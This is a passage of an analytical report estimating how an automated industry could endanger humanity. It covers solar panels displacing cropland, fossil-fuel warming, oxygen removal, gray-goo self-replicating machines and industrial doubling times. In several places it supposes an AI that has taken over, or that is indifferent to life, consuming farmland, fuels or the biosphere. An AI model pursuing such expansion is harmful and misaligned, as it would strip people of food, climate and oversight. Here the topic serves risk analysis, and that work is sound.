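Fusion reactors could speed this up, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift over 3,000 kilograms off the Sun. But to finish within 10,000 years, the reactors would need more than 2,000 times the Sun's current power output. Earth could not stay habitable near such a project. A swarm of solar collectors would probably have darkened the planet long before then, because collecting sunlight is the easier first step.

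### Orbital data centres planned in 2026

SpaceX's Starmind is the largest real plan for computing in space. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite systems, approved up to a million orbiting data centres. Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and all of them by 2040, and that nine companies have plans of this kind.

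SpaceX itself connects the system to Dyson's idea. A notice from the FCC (2026) quotes the company's description of it as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star. It would be a very small step. According to *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026), each satellite will have panels of more than 250 kW. A million of them would supply about 250 GW, a little over 1 percent of the power humans now use and less than a millionth of a billionth of the Sun's output.

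The satellites would not noticeably dim the Earth either. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives their size as 70 to 75 metres. If each were a solid square 75 metres wide, and all one million hung directly between Earth and the Sun, they would block about 0.004 percent of Earth's sunlight, around a twentieth of the Sun's normal variation. The real figure would be far lower, because the panels are much smaller than such a square and many satellites would follow the line between day and night, where they would cast little shadow on Earth.

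SpaceX may never launch most of its million planned satellites. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX said in its filing that adding 100 GW of orbital computing a year, its goal, would take thousands of launches annually, but regulators have cleared its Starship rocket for only about 145 a year. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject the plan, but the gap in launch numbers doesn't depend on his opinion. Even if SpaceX launched all million satellites, their combined power would have to double about 50 times to match the Sun's output.

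## Farmland, air and water taken over by conventional industry

Ordinary solar farms would leave people without food if they covered enough farmland. Industry would not need a Dyson swarm to do this, since solar farms, coal mines and chemical plants already exist.

### Panels in place of crops

In a sunny place, a square metre of ground receives about 200 W of sunlight, averaged over day and night. A panel that converts 25 percent of this and loses a fifth of its output to dust, heat and wiring delivers 40 W. At that rate, panels on all the world's cropland would supply 33 times the power people use today.

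Actual solar farms yield less because they leave gaps to keep the panels from shading one another. Stid, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of agrisolar co-location on the food–energy–water nexus and economic security*, studied 925 solar arrays that had replaced crops in California's Central Valley. The arrays covered 3,930 hectares and could produce 2.53 GW in full sun. With nights and cloudy days included, the average is roughly 13 W per square metre.

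| Land covered | Panels edge to edge | Panels spaced as in California |
|---|---|---|
| All cropland (1.6 billion hectares) | 6 × 10¹⁴ W, or 5 doublings of today's energy use | 2 × 10¹⁴ W, or 3.4 doublings |
| All land (14.9 billion hectares) | 6 × 10¹⁵ W, or 8.3 doublings | 2 × 10¹⁵ W, or 6.7 doublings |

Solar power supplied about 3 × 10¹¹ W in 2025, so it would have to double nine to eleven times for panels to cover the world's cropland.

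An industry could fill the deserts first. Cropland is about a tenth of all land, so an industry that doubled every year would gain only about two months of growth by using it. But farmland is attractive early on because it is flat, already cleared and close to roads and power lines.

Farmland can earn far more under solar panels. The news site Good Good Good reports that Stid's team put the gain at $124,000 per hectare a year, 25 times the income from crops. That works out at about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, closer to what farms pay for electricity than to what power stations receive for it. A large increase in solar power would push the price down.

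Regardless of prices, a hectare of solar panels could power the production of more food than a hectare of wheat yields. The wheat yields about 3.6 tonnes a year, enough calories for about 17 people. The panels, spaced as in California, generate an average of 130 kW. Growing edible bacteria on hydrogen takes 500 W per person, so that electricity could feed about 260 people. People who lost their farmland could therefore be fed with about a fifteenth of the power generated there, if someone built the food factories and let them have the electricity.

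### What large solar fields do to the weather

An industry that kept to deserts could still harm distant farms. Lu and Smith's *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* describes simulations in which panels covered part of the Sahara. Covering a fifth of the desert warmed it by 1.5°C and the world by 0.16°C, while covering half warmed them by 2.5°C and 0.39°C. The hotter desert drew the tropical rain belt north, so the Sahara gained rain and the Amazon lost roughly as much.

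The earlier estimate of around 5°C of warming from panels on all land is more believable than one scaled up from the Sahara result. Half the Sahara is about 3 percent of the world's land, so scaling up would suggest 13°C, but the Sahara is much brighter than most land, so panels darken it more than they would a forest.

The effect on rain may not be the same elsewhere either. Li et al., in *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara*, found that the farms increased local rainfall in the Sahara but had little effect in other deserts.

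### Burning the remaining coal and gas

The World Economic Forum's *Solar and wind farms could change our weather* (2018) cites a study that estimated fossil fuels would cause 30 times as much warming as solar panels, which add heat by absorbing extra sunlight.

An automated economy would have a reason to burn fossil fuels, because they would let it grow faster. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that such an economy could double roughly every year with today's methods, but that giving up fossil fuels would stretch this to nearly two years. He expects climate damage, rather than supply, to limit how much fossil fuel an economy burns. An AI that didn't depend on a stable climate would have little reason to keep to that limit.

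Oil would run short first. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that the remaining oil could build an economy about twice today's size, and the remaining gas one eight to ten times today's size. Coal could support many more doublings of the economy.

Winkelmann, Levermann and colleagues (2015), in *Combustion of available fossil fuel resources*, put the attainable fossil fuels at 8,500 to 13,600 billion tonnes of carbon. If industry burned all of it and 70 percent stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would rise from 428 parts per million to between 3,200 and 4,900. Their climate model warms by 3.1°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. At that sensitivity, the world would become 11 to 13°C warmer than before industrialisation, enough to make humid heat deadly where most people live. With the wider range of sensitivities that Sherwood and Huber cite, the warming would be 7 to 19°C.

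The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, which contain 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon. At that rate, burning 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon would take 960 years. It would take about 17 years if the rate doubled every two years, and about nine and a half years if it doubled every year.

The fastest schedule is hard to believe because in its last year machines would have to dig up and burn half of all the fuel, much of it coal deep underground. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, each tonne of coal would need about four times as much mining equipment by the time the economy was ten times its present size. Solar panels would probably be the better investment well before the coal ran out.

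On that schedule, the burning fuel would eventually release about 21 W of waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface, more than the roughly 13 W that the added carbon dioxide would trap. The carbon dioxide would remain after the fuel ran out and the waste heat stopped. Winkelmann and colleagues find that after about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon are emitted, temperatures fall by less than 5 percent per thousand years. The surface would warm by a little under half a degree a year at first, giving people time to build shelters, but they could not wait in them for the climate to recover.

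### Whether industry could use up the oxygen

The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes of oxygen, based on figures in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology* (Keeling, Powell and colleagues, 2021). If industry removed just over half of it, people at sea level would be breathing the equivalent of 10 percent oxygen, close to the level at which most would die.

Burning fuel could not use up enough of the atmosphere's oxygen to make the air unbreathable. Keeling and colleagues calculate that burning 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon would use up about 1.6 percent of the oxygen. If all photosynthesis stopped and every plant and all the organic matter in soil decayed, that would use up another 1.2 percent. Even with Winkelmann's highest figure for fossil fuels, the total is about 5 percent. A breath at sea level would then contain about as much oxygen as a breath at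 450 metres does now.

To reach the 10 percent level, industry would have to burn about twelve times that highest figure, mostly carbon spread thinly through rocks such as shale. By then, carbon dioxide would make up several percent of the air, and the heat would already have killed people. Rusting iron and burning hydrogen also use oxygen, but no more than industry released when it extracted the iron from ore and the hydrogen from water.

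Livina, Vaz Martins and Forbes (2015), in *Tipping point analysis of atmospheric oxygen concentration*, warned that a fall in oxygen from 21 to 19 percent would cause significant health problems. But breathing 19 percent oxygen is equivalent to living at about 800 metres, half the altitude of Denver. Keeling and colleagues also reject the paper's forecast of rapid loss, because it extends a curve fitted to recent measurements without allowing for fuel running out. Atmospheric oxygen fell by a measured 0.0019 percent a year between 1992 and 2009, according to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. At that rate, losing half the oxygen would take about 26,000 years.

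### Poisons, and air that suits machines

Machines tolerate many gases that kill people, but poisoning the whole atmosphere would take enormous quantities. Making the air immediately dangerous everywhere would take about 130 billion tonnes of chlorine, more than a thousand years of world production. Sunlight breaks chlorine down within a day, while carbon monoxide lasts a couple of months and smoke about a week.

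Poisons like these kill mainly near their source. In 1984, about 40 tonnes of gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. Killing everyone this way would require factories almost everywhere people live, and an industry that widespread would probably have taken their farmland already.

Ozone-destroying chemicals are more worrying, because they last for decades and spread around the world. In simulations where countries never restricted them and production grew by 3 percent a year, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Pale skin would burn in about five minutes of midday summer sun, though people could cover up or work at night. Crops would suffer too, but nobody has shown that farming would become impossible.

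An AI might also change the air on purpose, because oxygen and moisture corrode metal and cold air makes computers easier to cool. But sealing sensitive machines in nitrogen, as chip factories already do, would be far easier than removing oxygen from the atmosphere. Separating half the world's oxygen from the air would take nearly three years of output from solar panels covering all land. As a liquid, that oxygen would cover all land to a depth of 3.6 metres, and the AI would have to keep it at −183°C or bind it chemically. Cooling the planet also makes little sense for computing, since a 10°C drop would lower the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information by only 3.5 percent.

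### Fresh water and the sea

The world's data centres consumed roughly one cubic kilometre of fresh water in 2025, or about 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity, including water for power stations and chip factories. People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, mostly for farming, so data centres account for about one part in 4,000. Their water use can matter to a dry town with several of them, but it doesn't threaten humanity.

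If all energy use consumed water at the same rate, industry would need as much water as people now withdraw once energy use had doubled just over four times. After seven or eight doublings, it would need as much as the world's rivers carry to the sea. But machines can use seawater or be cooled with air. Desalinating as much water as people now withdraw would take about 8 percent of today's energy use, or half a percent of the energy used by an industry sixteen times larger. Whether people had enough water, like whether they had enough food, would depend on whether they were allowed a small share of that energy.

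Industry could more plausibly cover the ocean with solar panels than use up its water. Splitting all that water into hydrogen and oxygen would take more than 100,000 years, even with the power from panels on all the world's land. Floating panels over the whole ocean would generate about 760 times today's energy use, and the darkness beneath them would kill most plankton and fish. However, seafood provides only a small share of the world's calories, and losing the plankton would barely affect the oxygen supply.

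### Which would kill first

Loss of farmland is the most serious of these dangers, because industry could take enough land to starve most people after growing to only 11 to 33 times its current size. Industry would have to double about eight times before its waste heat warmed the planet by 10°C. If fossil fuel use doubled every year or two, it would have to grow by a similar amount to cause that much warming, which would then take decades to arrive. With slower growth, carbon dioxide would build up for longer and become deadly after fewer doublings than waste heat.

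| Route | Doublings of today's energy use before most people could die | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Panels on farmland | 3.4 to 5 if they cover cropland first, 7 to 8 if they cover it last | Calculation for the power; speculation about which land industry would take |
| Loss of fresh water | Just over 4, but only if industry uses river water and nobody desalinates | Rough calculation; speculation that industry would behave this way |
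| Burning coal, oil and gas | 8 to 9 if use doubles every year or two | Calculation from climate models; speculation that industry would mine so much coal |
| Toxic gases and ozone loss | Unknown | Calculation for the quantities; speculation about what industry would emit |
| Deliberate removal of oxygen | About 8 | Calculation for the energy; speculation about the motive |
| Burning up the oxygen | Out of reach with attainable fuels | Calculation |

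## Self-replicating machines that feed on living matter

Heat, darkness and lost farmland become deadly only once industry is many times larger than it is today. Machines that fed on living things could in theory multiply from a single microscopic machine, without mines or power stations. But nobody knows how to build such a machine, and experts disagree about whether anyone could.

### From Drexler's warning to Freitas's model

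In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined omnivorous "bacteria" and artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones with inedible leaves. The book gave the danger only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but a 1986 article in the magazine Omni spread the idea. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy revived the worry in a widely read essay for Wired.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to work out how fast this could happen. Freitas's hypothetical machine takes living things apart and builds copies of itself, mostly from their carbon. He thinks it would be so hard to design that it is highly unlikely to arise purely by accident. The smallest version he considers plausible has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and copies itself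 in roughly 100 seconds.

If every machine keeps making copies, their total mass grows like this:

M = M₀ × 2^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first machine, τ is the time it takes to make one copy, and M is the total mass after time *t*. Freitas estimates that the carbon in all living things could supply 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. That is 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first machine, or about 109 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take three hours. Freitas gets about two hours by assuming that each half-built copy already helps with the work.

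After 54 doublings, about half the total, the machines together would weigh 30 grams. The remaining doublings would bring that to more than a trillion tonnes.

The size of the biosphere hardly affects the result. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) puts the carbon in all living things at 550 billion tonnes, half of what Freitas assumed, so the machines would need just one fewer doubling. Wear and tear would also make little difference. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that real machines would break or wear out after a limited number of copies. But if each machine made only two copies before it failed, the population would take just 44 percent longer to reach the same size.

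The machines would also have to spread. Freitas calculates that a colony that started in one place and drifted on the wind would take about a month to cover the world. Colonies that started in many places at once could do it in hours.

### How heat limits the speed

Freitas's central argument is that machines working this fast would cook their own food. He uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of complex carbon machinery would release about 100 million joules of heat. Freitas multiplies this by the mass of all living things, which he puts at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, to get 5 × 10²³ J. By the same radiation law that applies to waste heat, his model planet would radiate an extra 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W if it were 4°C warmer. The time needed to get rid of the heat is therefore:

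5 × 10²³ J ÷ 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

Faster conversion would make the planet hotter, and a more efficient process would release less heat. The table gives some of Freitas's results in everyday units.

| Warming of the planet | Time at 100 million J per kg | Time at 0.1 million J per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | About 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 6 to 7 weeks | 1 hour |
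| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 219°C, when wood can catch fire | 3 to 4 days | 5 minutes |

Drexler thought the lower energy figure might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that came close. Plants and other photosynthetic life use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they capture, so 100 million is a reasonable guess for an early machine.

Freitas found the result reassuring because satellites could spot the heat and 20 months would be long enough to release defensive machines. He recommended constant infrared monitoring of Earth's surface and an international moratorium on building self-replicating hardware that could forage for itself. Joy had warned in his essay that a defensive shield might attack the living world, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. Freitas's defence also depends on people being able to use it, so 20 months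 of warning would be of little use if an AI had already taken over.

Even 20 months may be far too long. Freitas's total of 5 × 10²³ J is five times what he says burning the entire biosphere would release. The machines would have to get the rest of their energy elsewhere, most likely from sunlight, which would warm the planet anyway, so only the energy stored in living things would add new heat. On current estimates of biomass, that is about 1.9 × 10²² J. In Freitas's model, the planet could radiate this away in about three weeks while staying only 4°C warmer. Even if all the heat stayed in the air, the air would warm by about 4°C on average.

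Local heat is a stricter limit. The living matter on an average square metre of land holds about 110 million joules of energy. If machines released this within an hour, the heat would be about thirty times as intense as noon sunlight and would start fires. If they released it over a day, the heat would be slightly stronger than noon sunlight. Heat therefore rules out Freitas's two-hour version, but not Drexler's "matter of days".

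People would be in mortal danger long before the machines had eaten everything. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that crops are only about 2 percent of the world's plant matter. Even at Freitas's 20-month pace, machines that ate crops first could finish them in under two weeks. Machines that could digest anything could also digest people, who make up about 0.01 percent of living matter. A shelter with years of food would protect people only if it kept the machines out.

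### What living matter is worth to an AI

Freitas points out that living matter is unusual because it supplies both carbon and energy. Rocks contain thousands of times more carbon than all living things, but hardly any usable energy. Plants also grow over most of the land, so a machine that could feed on them would need no supply chain. This would matter most to an AI that still had little industry.

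Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. Freitas calculates the same ratio in his paper. He assumes each square metre of land holds 10 kg of living matter with 10 million joules of recoverable energy per kilogram, and compares the total of 100 million joules with at most 10 million joules of visible sunlight over an eight-hour day.

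Newer data give a similar figure. Resilience's *The Earth's Battery Is Running Low* reports an estimate that living matter containing 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon holds about 3.5 × 10²² J. At that ratio, today's 550 billion tonnes of carbon hold 1.9 × 10²² J. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) puts the dry weight of all life at 1.1 trillion tonnes, which would release about 2.1 × 10²² J if it all burned like wood.

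| Surface | Carbon in living matter | Energy per square metre | Equivalent in average sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land | 470 billion tonnes | 110 million J | 7 days |
| Cropland, crops only | 10 billion tonnes | 22 million J | 1.4 days |
| Ocean | 6 billion tonnes | 0.6 million J | 50 minutes |

The last column assumes 185 W of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. On that assumption, Soares's figure is about right for land but far too high for the ocean. The match on land is even closer if we compare electricity output. A power station might turn 40 percent of the plants' energy into electricity, and a solar panel 25 percent of the sunlight. The living matter on a square metre of land would then yield as much electricity as a square metre of solar panel produces in about 11 days.

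An AI could burn the plants on a piece of land only once. A solar panel on the same ground would generate more energy than that in less than two weeks and keep working for decades. The energy stored in all living things would run today's world economy for about 32 years, but it equals less than two days of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or 50 millionths of a second of the Sun's output.

The energy in living matter would be most useful early in the expansion. If an industry started at today's size and doubled every year, living matter could supply all its energy for about four and a half years. But coal, oil, gas and mined uranium hold more than 30 times as much energy, and machines for extracting them already exist. Once solar panels covered all the land, they would produce ten times as much energy every year as all living things contain.

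Energy alone is therefore a weak reason to consume the biosphere, though an AI completely indifferent to life might do it for even a small gain.

### Whether molecular assemblers are possible

Freitas's machine is a molecular assembler, a device that builds things by placing molecules precisely where they will react. The best-known dispute over whether such devices are possible was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which they debated the question.

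Smalley had said that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which drive chemical reactions and build proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without them.

Smalley accepted this but replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. Drexler said he meant something more like a factory, in which conveyors and mechanical arms bring molecules together without liquid. Smalley thought this would usually produce the wrong reaction, because pushing two molecules together doesn't control all their atoms.

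Neither man could settle the question. Drexler had detailed calculations but no working device, and Smalley had good reasons to expect trouble but could not prove that every design would fail. In 2006 a US National Research Council review concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become.

Smalley's objections are also weaker against ecophagy than against Drexler's factories. A machine that eats plants only has to make more of itself, not steel or silicon, and Smalley agreed that water-based molecular machinery can do precise chemistry. He argued that a water-based machine would have many weaknesses, but these would make it easier to destroy, not impossible to build.

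### Shortages of chemical elements

Even a working assembler might run short of raw materials. Freitas compared the elements in several published designs with those in living things and rocks. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to what the machines would need, and waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. At that rate, 109 doublings would take about five days instead of three hours. The shortage could also make each copy more destructive, because a machine that got all its sulphur from living things would have to take apart about 40 kg of them for every kilogram it built.

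Machines made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen might avoid the shortage, because they could get everything they needed from the air and run on sunlight. In Freitas's model, such machines could block out the Sun in two days using 0.2 percent of the carbon in the atmosphere. The dimming would reach 1 percent only about three and a half hours before the sky went completely dark, though sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines sooner.

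This is the most alarming of Freitas's scenarios because the machines would need neither living matter nor an energy source that added much heat. In the mailing-list post *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) doubted that anyone could build a replicator from those four elements alone, since most fairly large designs at the time also used metals or other heavier atoms. Freitas himself thought it would be very difficult.

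### Factories that cannot live in the wild

Drexler came to think that useful manufacturing didn't need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler says his paper with Phoenix, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, showed that systems without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient. A factory could make parts for another factory, so production could still grow by doubling. But the machines would be fixed in place and depend on outside supplies, like a car factory's robots. If one broke loose, it could not feed or copy itself.

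There is a strong argument against engineers accidentally building a self-replicating machine that feeds on living matter. Such a machine would have to move around, digest anything it met and carry its own instructions, making it harder to build than a fixed factory and worse at making useful products. Engineers would therefore have little reason to create one as a step towards building something else.

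The argument that fixed factories work better than self-replicating machines does not rule out someone deliberately building a replicator that feeds on living matter. Drexler still regarded runaway replicators as physically possible, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), though nobody could have made one with the tools of the time. But if fixed factories do work better, an AI that wanted more computers or spacecraft would also usually choose them, even if it didn't care what happened to the forests.

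### What living cells show, and what engineers can do

Cells already do most of what sceptics of self-replicating machines find implausible. They build copies of themselves from molecules around them, repair damage and correct many of their errors. Freitas notes that the fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, while many other cells take hours or days. At one doubling every 20 minutes, the descendants of a single bacterium would reach the mass of Freitas's machines in about a day and a half.

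Bacteria have had billions of years to consume all living matter and never have. They run out of food, poison their surroundings with waste, and get eaten or infected. Each species can digest only some materials under some conditions. Most bacteria also grow far more slowly than they could. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of bacterial mass lies deep underground or below the seafloor, where it takes several months to thousands of years to replace itself.

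Life shows that self-replication is possible, but not that one machine could consume everything. It is reassuring that no natural bacterium has done so, but this isn't conclusive, because evolution has not tested every possible design. An engineered machine might use materials that no enzyme can break down or resist every natural predator. It would still have to find energy and scarce elements, and each extra ability would make it more complicated and probably slower to copy.

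As of late 2026, nobody is known to have built a general molecular assembler, let alone one that could survive outdoors. Researchers can move single atoms and make individual chemical bonds with the tip of a scanning microscope, but only slowly and usually in a vacuum. DNA structures can copy simple patterns if people supply ready-made parts. None of these devices can gather raw materials and build a complete copy of itself.

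Biological engineering is much further along because it starts with cells that already replicate. Researchers have built stripped-down genomes in the laboratory and used them to make bacteria that grow and divide in a rich nutrient broth. In 2025 a team used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the viruses worked, but they needed living bacteria to copy them.

The closest thing to a present-day warning about ecophagy came in December 2024, when 38 scientists writing in *Science* urged researchers not to create "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise them, so they could spread widely and kill many plants, animals and people. The scientists estimated that such bacteria were at least ten years away.

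## How fast an automated industry could grow

A colony of bacteria can double in twenty minutes, while human energy use has taken about 29 years to double. The doubling time of an industry that needed no human workers would fall somewhere in between, and the danger it posed would depend largely on how short that time was. After about eight doublings of today's energy use, industry would give off enough waste heat to warm the planet by 10°C. That would take more than two centuries at the historical rate, but eight months if energy use doubled every month.

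Researchers have tried to estimate how long an automated industry would take to double in size, based on what factories buy from one another, the energy it takes to build a power supply, and how quickly animals multiply and machines get cheaper. Their estimates range from a few days to two years.

### What factories need in order to copy themselves

Damon Binder, who studies catastrophic risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed estimate in a 2026 series of articles, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts with US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. One entry, for example, shows how many dollars of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The 2017 set covers about 400 industries.

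The method has a good record. Binder notes that its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points.

Suppose that machines do all the work and their owners put everything they produce into building more machines. For an economy with a single industry, the growth rate would be:

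g = (1 − a − d) / k

Here *a* is the share of output that the industry uses up as materials and power, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *k* is the value of the buildings and equipment needed to produce one unit of output a year. If *a* is 0.4, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.8, then *g* is about 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*, or 1.1 years.

With 400 industries, *a*, *d* and *k* become large tables of numbers, and growth also depends on the mix of industries. An economy with many restaurants and few steel mills can't build factories quickly. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix in which every industry grows at the same, highest possible rate. In Binder's version of that mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction makes up almost 20 percent instead of 5.

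Binder calculates a doubling time of 1.1 years if labour is free, assuming 2017 methods and working hours. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would be useless without workers.

The table shows what happens when factories run around the clock and complications are added one at a time. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

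| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment takes a month to enter service, and buildings take six | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots adds little to the doubling time because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock would replace about $260,000 of wages a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 11 to 18 months.

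Computing is the less certain of the two. Binder relies on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. His tenfold test covers only part of that range. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that AI a thousand times more expensive to run could slow growth a lot, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

The choice of power supply matters more. Without construction delays, an economy running entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 22 months at 2023 costs, or 18 months at the costs projected for 2030. With nuclear power, it would double in about 17 months. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed, so his doubling times for solar are probably too short.

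Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable, he found doubling times ranging from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. The estimate of a yearly doubling is therefore not specific to American data.

### The slow start

Rapid growth could not begin immediately, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to change what the economy produces if machines could suddenly do all human work. Binder imagines a planner who decides how much to invest in each of 71 industries while keeping consumption at or above today's level.

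In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries because power stations need a lot of equipment and already make up a large part of the economy. With realistic construction delays, electricity takes about four years to double and roughly another two to double again. After that, growth approaches the maximum rate. The model has more than 20 million robots at work by about the fourth year, compared with about 38,000 humanoids that manufacturers actually shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

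Growth could speed up sharply even if few people took part. In a simpler version of the model, investors put only 0.1 percent of national income into factories that copy themselves, and the whole economy still doubles in about twelve years.

No real economy has a planner who knows what every industry needs. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought briefly discuss this in a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* One listener argued that a superintelligence could do the calculations that markets now do, but would struggle to find out what other people and companies wanted and would accept. The listener thought this problem would mostly disappear if one system ran everything. Binder's schedule may therefore fit an industry run by a single AI, as might exist after a takeover, better than it fits a market economy.

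### Older methods and smaller machines

Factories today suit a world in which workers are expensive and investors can wait decades for returns. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow by using current or past production methods that suit it better.

An automated steelworks would need no offices, canteen or payroll staff. Its machines also would not have to last 30 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in that time, so a 30-year-old machine would be a negligible part of it, and it would be better to build flimsier machines from less material. It could also help to return to older methods, since a steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel, and robots would make labour cheap. Binder's central estimate with all these changes is a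 doubling time of four to eight months.

At that speed, construction delays become a serious obstacle. Binder uses a simple model to show why:

g = r × e^(−gL)

In this formula, *r* is how fast the economy would grow without delays, and *L* is the delay in years between making equipment and using it. If *r* is 2 and the delay is six months, the growth rate *g* is 1.13 and the economy doubles in about seven months. If engineers then made the machines ten times as productive, raising *r* to 20, the growth rate would only triple, and the economy would still take nearly two and a half months to double.

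An engineer who commented on the article suggested making everything smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a small scale. The engineer estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, and the shop would eventually have to make full-sized goods. Nobody has built such a shop, so the figure is a guess.

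### How quickly a power supply could pay for itself

Binder then looked for a limit that better technology could not easily overcome. Every machine takes energy to build, so an industry can't grow faster than its power sources can supply the energy to build more power sources. If a solar panel takes 100 million joules to make and delivers 10 million a day, its energy payback time is ten days. The growth rate can then be at most one-tenth a day, so the number of panels takes at least seven days to double.

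Ordinary silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 million joules to make. It delivers 40 W on average, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours.

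Power lines and storage add much more. With 1,000 km of transmission and batteries made from iron ore, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. The smelters and factories that make all this also take energy to build, and they matter more when growth is fast, because each factory has had less time to produce anything before the economy needs the next one. For this system Binder's limit on the growth rate *g*, measured per day, comes from:

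10.4g + 154g² = 1

The first term is the energy in the power system and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time to build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

Binder's three other designs, with shorter lines or no batteries, double in 9 to 23 days. He finds that the shortest doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month even if transport added as much as twelve days to each step in the supply chain. Replacing his lightweight factories with ones like today's gives a doubling time of 32 days.

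### What the energy limit leaves out

These results show that energy alone does not rule out doubling in a few weeks. They don't show that an industry could grow that fast, because something else may be slower, as Binder's tables suggest. When he set the cost of energy to zero in a version of his model with round-the-clock factories and no offices, the growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which cuts the economy's doubling time from seven months to between five and six. To double in weeks, engineers would also have to make almost every other part of industry, including machine tools and steel, much faster to reproduce.

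Robots, vehicles and computer chips are the largest gap in Binder's analysis. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but accepts that complex machines, with their long supply chains, might. He finds them harder to analyse from physical principles than a sheet of plastic or a copper wire.

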